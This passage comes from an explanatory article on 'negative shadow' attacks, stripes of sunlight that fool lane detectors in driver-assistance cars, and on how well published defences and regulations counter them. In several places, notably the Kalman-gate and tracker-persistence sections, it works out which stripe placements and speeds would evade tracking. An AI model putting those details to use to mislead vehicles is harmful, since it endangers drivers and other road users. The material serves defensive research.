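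These crashes involved failures to respond to a stopped vehicle, not lane errors, and the drivers weren't typical. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. But the crashes show that a car can continue in hands-free mode while its driver is unfit to supervise it. The NTSB called for better detection of distraction and for federal performance standards for partial automation.

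Better displays could help drivers notice the error. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. In a negative shadow attack, such a display might show the path crossing the real lane line before the car turned, but this would help only if the driver looked at it and had time to act.

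## Defences and what they cost

A defence against negative shadows has to remove false lines without removing real ones. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the Clemson group tested five defences but measured only how well they remove false lines. Four alter the camera image before it reaches the detector, and the fifth tracks lines over several frames. All five work with an existing detector without retraining it.

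The researchers started with images in which a drawn stripe had already produced a false line. They applied a defence, ran the same detector again and counted the stripes that no longer worked:

defence success rate = stripes neutralised / stripes that worked before the defence

This score does not measure whether the detector still finds real lines. A defence that replaced every image with a black rectangle would score 100%, because the detector would find no lines.

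| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, 4–5 bits | about 10–12% (TwinLiteNet, HybridNets), up to about 18% (CLRerNet) |
| Gaussian noise | close to 0% |
| Median blur | close to 0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 1 | about 39–45% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 or higher | typically below 25% |
| Kalman-filtered tracking | 58.5–68.0% |

The group doesn't state how many images it used, so the margins of error are unknown.

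### Why altering the image does little

The four image defences mainly remove fine detail, but a negative shadow is a large, high-contrast shape.

Bit-depth reduction stores each colour channel with fewer brightness steps, such as 16 (4 bits) instead of the usual 256. The group's standard stripe raises the lightness *L*\* by 25. On a road with an *L*\* of 30, that is about 60 of the 256 steps in standard image coding, so the stripe is still about four steps brighter than the road after rounding to 4 bits. Coarser rounding can even increase the contrast between them, since a single bit would turn this road black and the stripe white.

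Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel. Averaging over 100 pixels shrinks the noise to a tenth, so a long shadow stripe still stands out. Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of a square window around it, which erases specks and lines narrower than half the window. A window large enough to erase the shadow stripe would also erase a painted line of the same width.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and simplifies the pattern within each block. At quality 1, common JPEG software rounds each block's average brightness to steps of about 32 on a 0–255 scale and discards most of the detail. Stripes can survive as chains of bright blocks, and more than half of them did. The researchers expect such harsh compression to harm normal lane keeping too, but didn't measure this.

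Noise has worked better against patch attacks. *Securing the Lane* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology, tested defences against them on four networks in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Gaussian noise and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, significantly reduced the attacks' success without loss of accuracy. Gaussian blur did not help much.

The difference probably lies in how the patches work. In *Highway Hijackers*, an earlier Graz study with the same simulator and networks, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) adjusted each patch over hundreds of rounds until the network's output shifted to one side. Such a pattern can depend on small differences between pixels, which noise disrupts. A negative shadow, a stripe of sunlight, already looks like a line and needs no such pattern, so the Graz result gives no reason to expect noise to stop it.

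### How tracking rejects a new line

Many trackers reject detections that fall too far from the Kalman filter's prediction, using a limit called a gate. A common rule accepts a detection only if

|detection − prediction| ≤ 3 × √(*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and *R* is that of the detection. Suppose the typical errors are 5 cm for the prediction and 10 cm for the detection. The limit is then 3 × √(25 + 100), or about 34 cm. If a stripe suddenly appears half a metre from the tracked line, the tracker rejects it and relies on its prediction.

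A stripe that starts close to the real marking can pass the gate. The group based its brightness tests on a stripe 10 cm from the marking and angled 8° away from it. If the detector reports this stripe instead of the marking, the first detection is well within the limit. Whether later detections also pass depends on speed. The errors above give the filter a gain *K* of *P*/(*P* + *R*), or 0.2, so each detection moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the detected position.

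At 10 mph and 20 frames a second, the stripe diverges from the marking by about 3 cm per frame. The gap between detection and prediction levels off at 16 cm, so the tracker follows the stripe. At 60 mph the stripe diverges by 19 cm per frame, and the gap exceeds the limit on the third frame. These figures apply to a simple filter that predicts the line will stay at the same sideways position. A tracker that also estimates the line's slope, as it must on bends, could follow the stripe at either speed.

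A tracker can accept a stripe farther from the marking if the stripe stays in view. Trackers can't reject new lines forever, because real ones begin at junctions and where worn paint resumes, so they commonly accept a line once it has appeared in the same place for a set number of frames. A negative shadow passes this test, as paint does, because it hardly moves on the road in the few seconds a car takes to pass it.

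A car at 60 mph passes a 35 m stripe in about 26 frames, and its camera detects the stripe before the car reaches it. A tracker that waited more than 26 frames before accepting a new line, so as to avoid following the stripe, would also ignore a real new line for at least 35 m.

The group reports the best result for tracking but doesn't describe the tracker's gate, its motion model or how long it waits before accepting a line. It also doesn't explain how it obtained a series of frames, since the stripes in the original test were drawn on a still image. The success rates therefore don't show how the tracker would perform in a car that keeps the stripe in view for several seconds. In the group's test, 32% to 41.5% of the stripes still produced an accepted false lane.

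### The brightness filter of 2024

*Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* proposed a different defence, called "Luminosity Filter Pre-Processing". The filter evens out the brightness of the image, finds spots much brighter than their surroundings and removes those it classes as artificial. Its reported success rates were 74% for CLRerNet, 87% for TwinLiteNet and 100% for HybridNets.

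These results are much better than any in the 2026 version, which doesn't mention the filter or explain why the group dropped it. But the two sets of results come from different test images, so they don't show that the filter is better than tracking.

The hardest part of the filter's task is telling lane paint from sunlight before it removes anything, because both are much brighter than their surroundings. The group writes only that the filter uses "contextual cues" to do this. Without a count of the real lines that survived, the 100% for HybridNets could mean that the filter recognised every stripe or that it removed bright lines in general.

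The group's later contrast test doesn't solve this problem either. Dimming the stripe removed most of the false lines, but the researchers already knew where each stripe was, whereas a car's software would have to find it.

### Measuring the harm to normal driving

Neither version of the study measures how a defence affects normal lane keeping or tests an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the stripes to get past it. The researchers' search program needs only a detector's output, so they could have run it again on each defended detector.

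Xu and colleagues' 2021 defence separately checks each line that LaneNet detects. The program cuts out a narrow strip of the image along the line and straightens it, and a small three-layer network classifies the line as real or false. The researchers trained this network on real lane lines and on false ones that started on a real line and then veered away. They measured an increase of about 10% in running time.

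The check can be stricter or more lenient. The table shows the trade-off for attacks that alter the whole image slightly.

| Real lines wrongly rejected | False lines missed, ordinary attack | False lines missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

At the most lenient setting, the check misses half of the adaptive attacks, about three times as many as ordinary ones. A stricter setting catches more attacks but can become a nuisance by rejecting real lines. A system that checks two lines 20 times a second and wrongly rejects 5% of real ones would lose a real line twice a second on average. A tracker could fill in these gaps if they were scattered, but not if they were concentrated on one stretch of worn paint.

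The check might not work on a negative shadow (a stripe of sunlight) without retraining. Most of the false lines in its training data ran over plain road, but a negative shadow leaves a bright band along the middle of the strip, as paint does. Xu and colleagues suggest matching the false examples to the expected attack, which here would mean adding sunlit stripes.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a planner that accounts for the network's uncertainty. In simulation, dirty road patches pushed the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways but the modified version only 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91%. The method depends on the attack making the network less certain. A clear stripe shaped like a lane line might not, and the Clemson group reports no confidence scores to check this.

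### Cues the group did not test

Lane width is probably the easiest thing to check. Software could reject any lane narrower than the car plus a small margin. This would have ruled out the false lane in the field trial, which was narrower than the car. It would rarely reject a real lane on public roads, because even lanes narrowed for roadworks have to fit a car.

A width check wouldn't stop every attack. In the 2024 head-on simulation, the two stripes were half a street's width apart, which could be the width of a normal lane. But the check would make the attack harder to build, because a level canopy would have to be about as wide as a lane.

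A car could use a map to detect a false lane that leads off the road. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which is too imprecise to show which line is real. Comparing the lane's direction with the road's direction on the map is easier, since a path 6° away from a straight road should stand out if the map is accurate. At roadworks, however, a system that relied on an outdated map would reject the temporary lines it should follow.

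LiDAR could help distinguish lane paint from sunlight because it scans the road with its own laser. Lane paint usually reflects more of the laser than asphalt does, while a patch of sunlight doesn't change the asphalt's reflectance. A bright line in the camera image with no match in the LiDAR data would therefore be suspect. This check could also reject real lines whose paint is worn or wet, and many Level 2 cars have no LiDAR. The Clemson group leaves sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors, to future work.

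The camera may already record a colour difference that helps distinguish a sunlit stripe from white paint. If shaded road receives 0.8 units of red light and 1.2 of blue from the sky, and direct sun raises both to 5, a sunlit stripe is 6.3 times as bright as the shade in red but only 4.2 times in blue. White paint would be brighter than the road around it by nearly the same factor in both colours. The camera's white balance doesn't affect this comparison, because it scales each colour equally inside and outside the stripe.

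Yellow paint makes the colour check less reliable. It reflects little blue, so it also stands out more in red than in blue, and many centre lines in the United States are yellow. A crude colour rule would reject these real lines, and missing a centre line could lead to a head-on crash. The group's still images can't be used to test this defence because the drawn stripes lack the colour difference.

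### Training on misleading shadows

A carmaker could also retrain the detector on images with sunlit stripes labelled as plain road. The Clemson group didn't try this, but experiments with natural shadows give some idea of what to expect.

In *LanEvil*, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called attention area mixing. They picked out images on which a detector performed worse than average. For each one, they calculated which areas had most influenced the output and extracted those that didn't overlap enough with real lines. They then pasted these misleading areas into other training images, which kept their correct lane labels.

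Across all the illusions, this raised the average accuracy of two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, by 3.76%. Other training methods, such as mixing whole images or hiding parts of them, mostly raised it by less than 1.5%. Adversarial training had helped against patches in the Graz study but reduced accuracy here by 1.45%, so training on one kind of misleading image evidently doesn't help against every other kind.

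The illusions had cut the two detectors' accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points. If the 3.76% gain is also in percentage points, it offset about three-quarters of that loss. But some of the gain may have come from better performance on ordinary images. It also may not mean that the detectors marked fewer false lines, because accuracy in this benchmark doesn't count them.

In the 2026 benchmark LanEvil++, Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using areas that the detector had largely ignored, which raised the average gain to 4.23%. The change didn't seem to make the detector less accurate in other difficult conditions. When they tested LaneATT under snow, blur, noise and compression, its accuracy stayed between 74% and 88%, and in several of these conditions it was 1 to 2 points higher than with the other training methods.

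One set of results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When the researchers varied the method's settings, LaneATT scored about 89% to 90%, well above its original averages of 73.5% with illusions and 78.9% without them. A gain of about four points is too small to explain the difference. The researchers may have used different images for that test, but they don't say which ones.

A detector trained on negative shadows might learn to ignore bright lines in shade and so miss real paint under trees, where sun and shadow alternate. Developers would need to train it on both kinds of scene and count the real lines it misses as well as the false ones it detects.

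### Regulations and standards

UN Regulation 79 sets rules for steering equipment, including lane centering, in the countries that apply it. Within the conditions the carmaker specifies, the system must keep the car from crossing the lane markings, and the driver must be able to override it with limited force. The lane-keeping test uses a curved track with markings on both sides, and the car passes if it doesn't cross them. The test doesn't check whether the car rejects false lines.

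UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 systems more broadly. It requires them to monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn the driver if not. Approval combines an audit of the carmaker's safety case with tests on a track and on public roads. An approval authority could therefore ask how a system copes with misleading shadows, but this is a weaker safeguard than a fixed test that every system must pass. In the United States, which doesn't use this approval system, carmakers certify their own vehicles.

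ISO 21448, one of two international standards on how carmakers develop these systems, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Developers must look for "triggering conditions" that could cause dangerous behaviour, assess the risk and reduce it where necessary. Bright lines under a pergola or railing are a clear example, but under the standard, developers choose which scenes to test.

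Deliberate attacks fall outside ISO 21448 and under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, which requires carmakers to identify threats and rate the possible harm and feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the attacker's expertise, equipment and window of opportunity. A negative shadow needs only cheap equipment, but the window is short because the sun moves. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe a test with false lane lines, and a carmaker could overlook this attack if it analysed only electronic intrusions.
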